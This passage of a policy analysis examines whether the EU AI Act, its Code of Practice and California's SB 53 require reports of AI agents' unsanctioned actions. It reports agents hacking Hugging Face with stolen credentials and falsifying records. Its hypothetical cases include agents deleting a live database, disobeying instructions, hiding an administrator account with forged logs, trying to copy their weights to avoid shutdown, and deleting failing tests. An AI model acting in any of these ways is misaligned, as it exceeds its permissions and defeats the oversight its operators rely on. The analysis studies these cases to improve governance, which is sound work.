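| An OpenAI team sees forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 16 July | 21 July | 31 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 20 July | 25 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI publicly acknowledges its part | 21 July | 26 July | 5 August |

Deadlines counted from May cannot apply to this incident, because they would have expired a month before the break-in. For a deadline to run from May, the events of that month would have had to be reportable in their own right. OpenAI's technical report mentions that on 26 May agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. A strict reader of the Code might call this a breach, but it was probably not a serious one.

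An early report could still have been useful. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert within five days, the authorities would have known about it by 2 July, eight days before the agents began using stolen credentials against Hugging Face. Under a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack.

Hugging Face's disclosure should not start OpenAI's reporting period either. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI knew about the intrusion but did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

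The best starting date for the deadline is 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence of the connection. The date of public acknowledgement would be a poor choice because the company decides when to make it. OpenAI contacted the European Commission before 21 July, well within the Code's five-day limit, but the date of its formal report is not public.

The deadline under SB 53 could be much later. If the incident met the conditions of the deception category only because agents had falsified their records, OpenAI discovered the incident when it learned of the falsification. That was no later than 26 August, when the outside investigators published their findings, so the 15-day deadline would have been 10 September at the latest. On this reading, the deadline may not have passed when Cal OES answered legislators on 10 August.

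### How long incidents went unnoticed

In 2026, developers were often slow to notice what their agents had done or to recognise it as an incident. OpenAI took about eight weeks after its staff saw the first sign to connect its agents with a break-in, and by then the victim had already disclosed it publicly.

The agents' activity on the German wiki took longer to expose. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that agents began posting there in May and that a moderator was deleting their pages by June. The outside researchers who exposed the activity found it only in late August. The agents also used the RubyGems registry in May, and independent researchers made this public in September.

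OpenAI staff learned of the wiki incident some weeks before it became public on 4 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). If "some weeks" means at least two, a five-day limit would have run out in August. Whether the limit applied is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, says the Code sets no deadline for this kind of event. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI was late, because the Commission has not disclosed when it received the company's report (CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*).

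Part of the delay came from how OpenAI classified the agent's behaviour. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and described it in research publications. It considered the wiki incident similar to cases it had already shared. Staff who see an agent's behaviour as a research finding may never pass it to the people who decide whether to notify an authority. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI announced an internal framework in mid-September meant to speed up reporting.

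Anthropic found its first three break-ins only by reviewing past test runs. OpenAI also reviewed past training and test runs after July, using improved monitoring.

The tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses to check agents' actions in its products. When OpenAI later applied that review to some of the records, it found that the review would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. In August OpenAI announced that it was putting much more computing power into monitoring its models' reasoning so that it could step in sooner.

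These cases cannot show how long detection usually takes, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found and minor ones that a company caught within an hour and never mentioned. Wider monitoring will also uncover old incidents, and each discovery will start a new reporting deadline. A rise in reports may therefore be due only to the increased monitoring.

### Who has to look

If a company has to report an incident only after becoming aware of it, the company has an incentive not to look. A laboratory that searches its old test runs may find break-ins that it then has to report and explain, which a competitor can avoid by leaving its records unread. Companies have other reasons to look, including their own security and the risk that a victim or a journalist finds out first, but these reasons are weakest for harmless actions, which seldom have a victim. The incentive not to look disappears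 only if the law also requires monitoring.

The AI Act requires both providers and deployers to monitor high-risk systems in use, but these duties will have little practical effect before December 2027. Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends periodic tests and continuous monitoring with automated alerts, according to Mondaq.

**General-purpose models with systemic risk.** Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of" serious incidents, which implies some effort to find them but does not specify how much. Signatories to the Code also promise to monitor a model from its release until they withdraw it, including in their own products that use it. The suggested methods include logging the model's inputs and outputs and reading its hidden reasoning.

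This promise does not cover models that a signatory has not released, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Signatories must track serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, but they need only "consider" the same monitoring methods for that purpose.

**Frontier models in California.** SB 53's reporting section does not require monitoring. A large frontier developer must follow its own safety framework when it looks for critical safety incidents, but it chooses the method. A smaller frontier developer has the same 15 days to report but does not have to publish a framework. OpenAI has since called for mandatory monitoring, which would close this gap for agents that companies run internally.

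## Harmless and beneficial actions: test cases under each law

Companies rarely have to report an agent's unsanctioned action if it did no harm, and neither law has a special rule for actions that did good. Each of the six invented cases below is tested under Article 73, Article 55 (with the Code of Practice) and SB 53. None of them clearly requires a report. The closest case in the EU is an agent that sends personal data to the police to stop a fraud. The closest in California is an agent that hides its actions from its developer.

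All six cases are set in late 2028, when Article 73 will cover both listed uses and regulated products. Every agent is new, operates in the EU and runs on a frontier model with systemic risk. The model's developer has signed the Code. The bank and hospital agents do high-risk work, because otherwise Article 73 could not apply to them.

The cases show which words in each law determine whether an action must be reported. They do not show how often agents take such actions, or what an authority would decide if a company disputed the facts. Each case tests a particular provision, so the number of "no" answers in the table does not indicate what share of real incidents goes unreported.

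| Case | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A coding agent deletes a customer's live database | No | Probably not | No |
| 2. A bank's agent changes a scoring rule without permission, and staff restore it in time | No | No | No |
| 3. A hospital's triage agent disregards an instruction and saves a patient | No | No | No |
| 4. A bank's agent sends loan applicants' data to the police and stops a fraud | Yes on a literal reading, probably not under the draft guidance | Yes on a literal reading, but no guidance settles it | No |
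| 5. A laboratory's agent hides its actions from the laboratory, and nothing is damaged | No | Not under the Act, possibly under the Code | Possibly |
| 6. An agent tries to copy its model's weights and fails | No | Not under the Act, possibly under the Code | No, unless it also deceived its developer |

A good result does not excuse a company from reporting if one of the listed harms also occurred. If none occurred, neither statute requires a report just because the agent acted without permission.

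### Case 1: a deleted database

A parcel company asks a coding agent to speed up its order system and tells it to work only on a test copy. The agent deletes the live database. The company restores the previous night's backup but loses a day's orders, worth €90,000.

Article 73 does not apply because writing code is not a high-risk use, and a larger loss would not change that.

Under Article 55, the model's developer would have to report serious harm to property. Even if data counts as property, which is unclear, the developer could argue that the harm was minor because the company had a backup and could use its database again the next day. Without the backup, that argument would be much weaker. The Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is another possible basis for requiring a report. Under the international standard that Pustozerova and colleagues follow, an attack includes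 an attempt to destroy an asset, and the agent destroyed one. But the agent used access that the company had given it, so calling this a cyberattack would stretch the usual meaning of the word.

SB 53 does not require a report because nobody was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion. It would not require one even if the agent had told the company that the database had crashed by itself, because the deception category covers only deception of the model's developer.

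### Case 2: a change that staff reverse

A bank allows an agent to recommend changes to the rules for scoring loan applicants, but only a credit officer may make them. On Friday evening the agent changes a rule itself. An officer notices on Saturday and restores the old rule before the bank has scored anyone.

Credit scoring is a high-risk use, and the agent's behaviour would count as an incident or malfunction. But it led to none of the listed harms, so neither the agent's provider nor the model's developer has to report it as a serious incident. SB 53 does not apply either. If the officer had not noticed until Monday, after the new rule had rejected 2,000 applicants because of their ethnicity, the provider and the developer would probably both have had to report it under the EU AI Act.

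Article 20 might still require the agent's provider to tell the authority about the continuing risk if the agent seemed likely to change the rules again.

Under the Code, this is a near miss, and the model's developer would not have to report a near miss alone. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that even when a near miss is relevant to a serious incident, the developer can leave it for a four-weekly update or the final report. They add that the developer has a commercial reason to treat near misses as unimportant.

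### Case 3: a disobedient triage agent

A hospital tells its emergency triage agent to rank patients strictly by the urgency score a nurse gives them. The agent notices a combination of symptoms the nurse missed and moves a woman with a low score to the front of the queue. Doctors find a tear in her aorta and operate in time.

The agent disobeyed a clear instruction in a high-risk setting, but nobody has to report it because no listed harm occurred. The definition of a serious incident has no category for justified disobedience.

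Suppose instead that the agent moved a man down the queue and he needed surgery because of the extra wait. His injury could be a serious incident even though the woman survived, because the Act does not allow a provider to offset one patient's injury against another's recovery.

If the triage agent is a medical device, however, its provider would not have to report the man's injury under Article 73. Paragraph 10, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article, limits reports about such devices to infringements of fundamental rights. Article 55 has no such limit, so the model's developer might still have to report the injury to the AI Office.

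The man's injury might also be reportable in California, but only if the agent's disobedience amounted to a "loss of control".

### Case 4: personal data sent to stop a fraud

A bank's agent that assesses loan applications discovers that a gang has applied for 20 loans using stolen identities. Although nobody has asked it to contact the police, it sends them the files of all 900 people who applied that month, including payslips and bank statements. The police arrest the gang, and the bank avoids losing €2 million.

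Whether one of the listed harms occurred depends on EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Under the preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation can have a legitimate interest in giving an authority relevant data about a possible crime. If the agent had sent only the gang's 20 applications, there might have been no infringement. Sending the police the finances of 880 other people is much harder to justify.

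The agent's good purpose may therefore help the bank under data protection law, because it is relevant to whether the disclosure was an infringement. But if it was, the AI Act makes no exception for a disclosure that stopped a crime, so on a literal reading the agent's provider must report it.

The Commission's draft guidance would probably lead to a different answer, because sending 900 files once is less serious than its examples of large-scale interference with rights. A cautious provider would still report, since a court might not limit the duty to large-scale interference. The model's developer faces the same question under Article 55, without any guidance.

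Gomez and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably identify an infringement of fundamental rights under time pressure. The bank's case supports their doubt, because the agent's provider would have 15 days to decide a question that lawyers could dispute for months.

SB 53 would not require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers death, bodily injury and property damage but not loss of privacy, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

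### Case 5: an agent that hides from its developer

A laboratory uses an agent running on an unreleased model to maintain the software that trains its next model. The agent gives itself a permanent administrator account on the training computers and edits the access log so that the account appears to belong to an engineer. Staff discover the account nine days later. The agent has used it only for routine maintenance, and nothing is damaged.

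Of the test cases, this one is the most likely to be covered by SB 53 but not by Article 73. During ordinary work, the agent used a deceptive technique against its developer to get around monitoring. Whether the laboratory must report this depends on whether the agent's conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the last condition of SB 53's deception category.

If the laboratory had already found that the model could carry out major cyberattacks, the laboratory should report the hidden administrator account, because it would make such an attack harder to prevent. If the model was a weak hacker and the computers had no outside connections, the laboratory could reasonably decide not to report it.

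Suppose the agent had used the account to repair a flaw that exposed the model's weights to theft, and had hidden the repair too. The laboratory could argue that the repair reduced the risk, but that probably would not settle whether the condition is met, because the condition concerns what the deception reveals about the model. A model that can secretly make a helpful change to the training computers can probably make a dangerous one in the same way.

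Article 73 does not apply because maintaining training software is not a high-risk use. Under Article 55, none of the four harms has occurred, and it is disputed whether the article covers unreleased models. The Code treats loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that its definition covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, potentially because of deception. Signatories have to assess and manage that risk, but they do not have to report every sign of it. The better argument for a report is that the forged log and hidden account were a serious cybersecurity breach, which the laboratory would have to report within five days.

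### Case 6: a failed attempt to copy weights

A laboratory plans to shut down one of its research agents for maintenance. The agent tries to copy its model's weights to an outside server so that it can continue its work, and makes no effort to hide this. A filter on outgoing data blocks the transfer.

SB 53 would not require a report even if the copy had succeeded, unless somebody was hurt as a result. If the agent had disguised the weights as ordinary log files to get them past the filter, the deception category could apply, provided the attempt also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

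None of the harms listed in the AI Act occurred. Under the Code, whether a signatory must report may depend, unusually, on whether the agent had permission to open the files containing the weights, because the Code's definition of exfiltration includes access to them. If the agent was not allowed to read those files, it may have committed a reportable breach before the filter blocked the transfer. If reading them was part of its job, only the transfer was unauthorised, and that failed.

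### A test with real incidents

Gomez and colleagues used mostly real incidents to develop rules for when an AI incident should prompt an international response. They reviewed the AI Act, the Code, SB 53 and the incident rules of other fields, such as aviation, nuclear safety and finance. They derived eight criteria from these and arranged them in a flowchart with three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries coordinate a response, "alert" means they share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international action is needed.

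They then worked through ten incidents from 2024 to 2026 and varied the facts to see when the outcome changed.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed hackers' use of Claude for espionage; sexualised images made by Grok without people's consent; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; false stories planted online to contaminate AI training data |
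| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; an OpenClaw agent's published attack on a software volunteer |
| Discard | A disrupted ricin plot in which AI's role was unknown; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada |

The Moltbook incident shows why Gomez and colleagues include near misses. Security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and could read about 1.5 million access tokens. They disclosed the flaw responsibly, and the exposure ended within hours. The actual harm was fairly low, but Gomez and colleagues estimated that malicious intruders could have caused severe or catastrophic harm. The incident led to an alert under their near-miss criterion, which covers narrowly avoided severe harm if the same fault could affect other developers' systems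 or other countries.

These outcomes are the flowchart's recommendations, not requirements of either law. Gomez and colleagues also compared both laws with each criterion, and found that most reporting duties apply only after harm is confirmed and that neither law requires a company to report a near miss alone. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado explain that waiting is dangerous because a developer that sees someone steal its model's weights is unlikely to see what the thief does with them. By the time anyone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

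Gomez and colleagues identify two main exceptions, the AI Act's category for infringements of fundamental rights and SB 53's deception category. The same provisions make the bank's disclosure and the hidden administrator account hard to decide. This agreement only modestly supports the table's verdicts, because both analyses interpret the same legal texts.

Their test provides limited evidence about agents, because only one of the ten incidents, the OpenClaw attack, was clearly an agent's unsanctioned action, and none involved an agent doing good. The paper also says that the framework excludes no field, yet it discards the Israeli case because of a military exclusion.

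Its claim that the espionage case "triggered a red line under SB 53" is also doubtful. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if it happens without meaningful human oversight and could foreseeably cause harm on the scale SB 53 specifies.

Some of the paper's references to SB 53 are also wrong. It cites section 1107(d) of the Labor Code for the definition of a critical safety incident, but in the California Legislature's text, that subdivision defines a foundation model. The definition that governs developers' reports is in section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code. Section 1107(c) of the Labor Code has a similar definition, but it applies to whistleblowers.

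The mix-up causes one substantive error. The paper says that a theft of weights qualifies if it damages property, but this is true only under the whistleblower definition. The paper also treats a legislative finding about AI risks, in section 1(j) of the bill, as part of the definition of catastrophic risk. Its references for voluntary reports and quarterly risk summaries are correct. These errors don't undermine the finding about confirmed harm, because the definition that governs developers' reports is narrower than the paper suggests.

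The flowchart would probably lead to an alert about the failed attempt to copy weights, because a successful copy could have been very harmful and other laboratories' agents might try the same thing. It would exclude the case of the disobedient triage agent, because saving the woman was neither a harm nor a near miss, even though the framework is designed to catch more than the present laws.

### Definitions that include near misses

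Several definitions outside these laws are wider. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event". Another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that potentially cause harm. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if harm has occurred. According to Gomez and colleagues, it uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's definition of an incident, but the Act has no separate duty to report hazards.

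SB 53 is harder to classify. Gomez and colleagues agree with Sidhu and colleagues that the deception category can give early warning, but they rightly distinguish it from a rule on near misses. SB 53 might require a report that the laboratory's agent hid its administrator account, even though no disaster was close. It does not cover the bank's case, in which the bank came much closer to harming its applicants.

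Wider definitions also have problems. Sidhu and colleagues ask where an incident ends and a near miss begins, and whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If the bank's agent changed the scoring rule every Friday and staff restored it every Saturday, a database could record one near miss a year or 52. Gomez and colleagues distinguish harm that a working safeguard prevents from harm that people avoid by chance, but they do not settle how to classify either. The filter that stopped the weights was a safeguard, while the officer happening to check the scoring rules on a Saturday was closer to chance.

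All these definitions depend on actual or possible harm. Someone could submit the triage case to a database that accepts near misses, but only by arguing that the agent's disobedience had endangered another patient.

### Where an unreportable action can still be recorded

**Voluntary reports to authorities.** A company can tell an authority about an action that it does not have to report, as OpenAI may have done with the German wiki. California's official channel is not well suited to this, because Cal OES's portal takes incident reports only about critical safety incidents, and each report has to explain why the event qualifies. A laboratory that wanted to report the failed copying attempt but did not think it qualified could not accurately give that explanation.

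SB 53 protects certain whistleblowers at frontier developers even when the company has not broken the reporting rules. An employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the Attorney General if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who found the hidden administrator account might meet that test, but one who found a harmless login probably would not.

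A large frontier developer must also have an anonymous internal channel, which employees can use if they believe in good faith that such a danger exists. The developer must update the employee monthly on its investigation and generally share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. From 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual, anonymised report on the employee disclosures his office has reviewed. The hidden account could therefore appear in official statistics even if the laboratory never reported it to Cal OES.

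These protections do not cover staff at the bank or the hospital, because neither is a frontier developer. In the EU, people with a professional connection to a model's provider can use the AI Office's anonymous tool.

**Public databases.** Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository accept submissions from the public, while the OECD's monitor collects incidents from reputable news media. The parcel company could report the deletion of its database, and the bank could describe the change to its scoring rule without naming any applicants. Outsiders could not submit the laboratory's cases because they would not know about them. The laboratory might also have good reason to withhold some details. Experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that incident reports can leak sensitive data, and a detailed account of the failed copying attempt could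 help someone get past the same filter.

**System cards.** Developers often release a model with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. SB 53 lets a frontier developer use one as its required transparency report. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, but SB 53 does not require a list of unsanctioned actions. The developer may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

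A system card is the most likely public record of the hidden administrator account or the failed copying attempt, because the laboratory already has the evidence and can explain what it changed afterwards. But SB 53's duty to publish applies only when a developer makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. If the laboratory used the model internally and then retired it, SB 53 would not require it to publish anything about that model.

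## Proposals to widen reporting and the objections to them

OpenAI and Governor Newsom have both called for broader incident rules in California, mainly in response to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. Their proposals would probably still leave out most unsanctioned actions that do no harm. A US government definition published in October 2026 is much broader, but companies follow it voluntarily.

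Two of the earlier hypothetical cases help show what each proposal would cover. In one, a software company's agent borrows an employee's password to run a test and changes nothing. In the other, a hospital's triage agent disobeys an instruction and saves a woman's life. Both hypothetical agents run on frontier models.

### What would trigger a report

In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to do so, and that Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of agents' hacks eighteen days earlier. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the proposed change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could" get past another organisation's security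 and expose its confidential data.

The word "could" means that the proposal would apply even if nobody had been harmed. It requires monitoring but does not mention reporting. Monitoring would still help, because SB 53 requires a company to report only what it discovers.

The proposal covers neither test case, since both agents are in ordinary use and neither breaks into another organisation. It would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the German wiki, where the agents took nothing confidential. Hoefer describes another incident that the proposal would not cover, because the model involved did not get past anyone's security. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

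In September, Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, he asked how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings. If "loss of control" means that people cannot stop an agent, neither test case would qualify, because staff could have switched off either agent at any time. A definition that covered anything an agent did against its operators' orders would include both cases, along with a great many trivial breaches.

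The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed in November. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), it recommends that companies report more incidents to government agencies and that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor of California's summary does not specify what would trigger a report. Jefferson Public Radio adds that the agencies' report deals only with catastrophic risk. If the new trigger keeps that limit, it will probably exclude both test cases.

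A 48-hour deadline would require reports in California sooner than the EU's Code of Practice does for most incidents. If it had applied to the Hugging Face attack and run from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, the report would have been due on 22 July. But combining a shorter deadline with a broader trigger would give companies less time to answer harder questions.

Arnold and Llerena begin with what the government would learn from a report. They suggest covering information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or demonstrates a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other events could also require one. They also want officials to be able to revise the list, because some events become less informative once people understand them.

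The borrowed password would probably count as a security failure, at least the first time. After the thirtieth similar login, a regulator might reasonably ask for a quarterly total instead of separate reports. The triage agent's disobedience could also qualify, because it was unexpected and showed that a clear instruction did not restrain the agent. The weakness of this test is that a developer could avoid reporting by claiming that it had expected the behaviour.

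The broadest definition is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by three US agencies: the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Under the agencies' definition, a "control incident" occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. The action need not affect anyone outside the company. Actions that follow an attacker's planted instructions do not count as uninstructed.

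This is very close to the meaning of an unsanctioned action. It would cover the login, which got around an access control, and the triage agent, which broke an explicit rule about its task. The good result would not exempt them. But both actions would have to be "significant", and the agencies leave a common severity scoring system for future work. The practices are written mainly for companies that train or evaluate agents, although they may also apply to deployers.

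| Proposal | Borrowed password | Life-saving disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's amendment | No | No |
| Newsom's September order | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control" |
| California's November report | Probably not | Probably not |
| Arnold and Llerena | Probably | Possibly |
| Federal "control incident" | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant |

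Even the broadest trigger would achieve little in these cases if only the model's developer had to report, because the developer may not know what the agents did, while the software company and the hospital do. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want New York to collect reports from the whole supply chain. They also argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk from an agent, and would consider the agent's autonomy, tools and setting.

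Their argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the results. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. A reporting law limited to the largest models could miss such an incident.

### What a report should contain and who sorts it

SB 53 requires little more than a date, a reason and a short description. Pustozerova and colleagues propose a much fuller record for agents, including the messages between the agent and its user, the agent's reasoning, the data it read and changed, and every tool it used. The record would also compare how much autonomy the designers allowed with how much the agent exercised, and identify whose permissions the agent was using at each step.

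In the password case, that last item would show that the agent had acted under an employee's identity, so an official could tell an unsanctioned login from one the employee had approved. But the list affects only what a report contains, so it would not make the login reportable.

Officials also have to decide which reports to examine first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report meant to guide how California carries out SB 53, counts this triage among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It also says the state needs to ensure that government receives enough information about serious incidents. Triage would not help with either test case at present, because neither would reach the officials doing it.

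If California widened its reporting trigger, triage would matter far more. An official with a hundred reports of agents using passwords without permission would want to know which agents had reached sensitive systems, hidden their actions or done the same thing before. A short description written by the company might not include any of this information.

### Volume and cost

The most practical objection to a low threshold is that minor reports could bury serious ones. As a rough comparison, a summary of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury, 18% caused minor injury and 82% caused none. It also gives an estimate that near misses are 300 times as frequent as harmful events. The percentages imply a much smaller ratio, so the estimate presumably includes mistakes that staff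 caught before they counted as safety events.

With 300 near-miss reports for every report of harm, an authority that received ten reports of harm a year would also receive 3,000 near-miss reports. At two hours each, assessing the near misses would require 6,000 hours of work a year, equivalent to between three and four full-time jobs. A state the size of California could afford this, but it would need people with the right expertise.

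Agents could produce far more reports. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's agent system Muse quickly passed four million users. If one user in a thousand had an agent that exceeded its permissions once a month, an authority that required a report of every case would receive 48,000 a year from that product alone. Nobody knows the true rate, but even a low one could overwhelm a small office.

Companies would bear much of the cost. They would have to store detailed logs, investigate minor events and pay lawyers to decide which ones qualified. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the administrative burden could itself lead to further failures. Engineers who have to fill out forms have less time to repair the agent. Industry has resisted such duties before. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of a separate bill on AI in critical infrastructure, removing the bill's incident reporting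 system appeared to resolve the main concern of opponents led by the trade group TechNet.

The best answer to both problems is to ask for more information about some events than others. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal database suggests mandatory reports for high-consequence events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and voluntary reports for near misses and operational failures. This would limit the number of mandatory reports, but the companies involved in both test cases could choose whether to report them and would have little reason to do so.

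Arnold and Llerena's approach would capture more events. They argue that state laws can cover a wider range of events because they now require so little information, with the narrower categories kept for more demanding disclosures. Companies could include many events in periodic reports, which they could aggregate and anonymise. In an urgent case, a company could send a minimal notice while it dealt with the problem and a full account later.

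Under such a system, the software company might report that its agents had used credentials without permission 30 times in a quarter, with a sentence on how they obtained them. It would keep the detailed logs in case an official asked for them. This would take little work, and the quarterly totals would show whether the problem was growing. However, the law would need to set minimum contents for the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no required contents, companies have a reason to do the assessment badly or skip it.

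### Legal exposure

A detailed incident report can be strong evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer explains that a candid report may describe what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want that information. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the best-known allegation rests on a figure that, according to the Attorney General, the company itself supplied.

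A company that expects its reports to appear in court will write them cautiously and may look less hard for incidents. A lower reporting threshold could therefore leave the government with more reports but less information. This is the strongest argument against a broad duty, and confidentiality does not fully answer it, because exempting a report from public-records requests keeps it from journalists but doesn't make the company immune from lawsuits.

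Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Pustozerova and colleagues cite a 2014 EU regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting of aviation occurrences. It requires identifying details to be removed and follows a principle called "just culture", which protects people from punishment for honest mistakes but not for gross negligence. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that reporting can be mandatory and still protect the person who reports, and they suggest a similar approach for Article 73.

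Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also drew on aviation when he proposed a small international pilot programme on 28 October. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he wanted countries to share lessons from serious failures and near misses, including those that do no harm and fall outside existing rules. The login could qualify if it revealed a significant risk. The triage agent's action is harder to include because the patient did better than she would have if the agent had obeyed.

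The comparison with aviation fails because in AI the duty to report falls on the company that built the product and profits from it. A pilot who reports a mistake often takes some career risk to protect other people, so a promise not to punish the pilot removes the main obstacle to reporting. Protecting an AI company from any consequences would also protect it from claims by people it had harmed.

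Removing names from reports would also work less well for AI than for aviation. Thousands of pilots can make the same mistake, but so few companies build the most advanced models that readers would soon identify the one behind an anonymous report of a thousand agents escaping a test. Aviation investigators can also question the crew, whose account is more dependable than an AI agent's account of its own actions. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators.

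A narrower protection might suit AI better. The law could bar a plaintiff from using a company's promptly filed report of a harmless event as evidence of wrongdoing, but let the plaintiff prove the same facts from other records. The company would have less to fear from reporting, and an injured person could still sue. Lawyers would no doubt dispute which evidence came from the report, and courts would have to decide.

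Individual employees are closer to pilots in aviation. The November report recommends extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. An engineer who had left the company could then report a concealed break-in with more protection than SB 53 now provides. This would help with serious cases that a company hides, but few people would report their company over something as minor as a single borrowed password.

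Opponents of a broader duty can also argue that voluntary disclosure already works, since OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their own break-ins. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, and notes that the public learned of recent ones through independent researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers information invites more scrutiny than a less cooperative competitor does. A general duty would reduce that disadvantage.

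### Leaks and security flaws

A report of how an agent escaped its test environment may describe a flaw that no one has fixed, so a central collection of such reports would be an attractive target for attackers. Pustozerova and colleagues say that someone could also attack a company just to make it disclose confidential information in a mandatory report. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, under which concern about exposing intellectual property has led to under-reporting.

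A company could largely answer this objection by keeping the full log and sending the authority only the information needed to assess the risk. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend replacing free text with standard categories, each broad enough to contain a reasonable number of reports. For the borrowed password, the entries might be "used another person's credentials", "no data changed" and "stopped without intervention", from which an outsider could learn very little.

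Officials learn less from the broad categories that provide this protection, particularly about behaviour that nobody has seen before. The triage agent, for example, would be hard to fit into any standard list. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that someone could submit carefully designed false reports and then work out a competitor's details from the published totals.

Secrecy can also endanger other companies. If an agent discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software, every organisation that runs the software needs a fix. The AI developer or the authority should tell the software's maker at once and publish the details later. For this reason, Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies.

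### Vague instructions

People often give agents broad goals, which makes it difficult to say what the agents are permitted to do. Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices, which was clearly unsanctioned. If the user had said "sort out my shopping", the purchase might or might not have been what the user wanted. A legal duty to report that depended on whether the user had permitted an action would be hard to enforce.

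The federal definition worsens the problem in one respect by covering "implicit" policies as well as explicit ones. Suppose a manager tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the test that keeps failing. Most engineers would say the agent broke an implicit rule. The company could reply that nobody had mentioned such a rule and that its agents often delete obsolete tests.

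NIST, NSA and CISA offer a partial solution by advising companies to give agents instructions that clearly state the scope of the task and any restrictions. A regulator could then compare an agent's action with a written limit. However, if only written limits counted, a company could avoid reporting by writing very few limits.

Technical permissions are a better starting point because a company's systems usually record which accounts and files it has given an agent access to, so the borrowed password is easy to classify even if the agent's task was vague. The triage agent is also a clear case, because the hospital gave it a specific instruction. The vagueness objection is therefore a good reason to limit compulsory reports to breaches of recorded permissions and explicit instructions, but a weak one for excluding all harmless actions, since a harmless breach can be just as clear as a damaging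 one.

### Where the proposals stand in law

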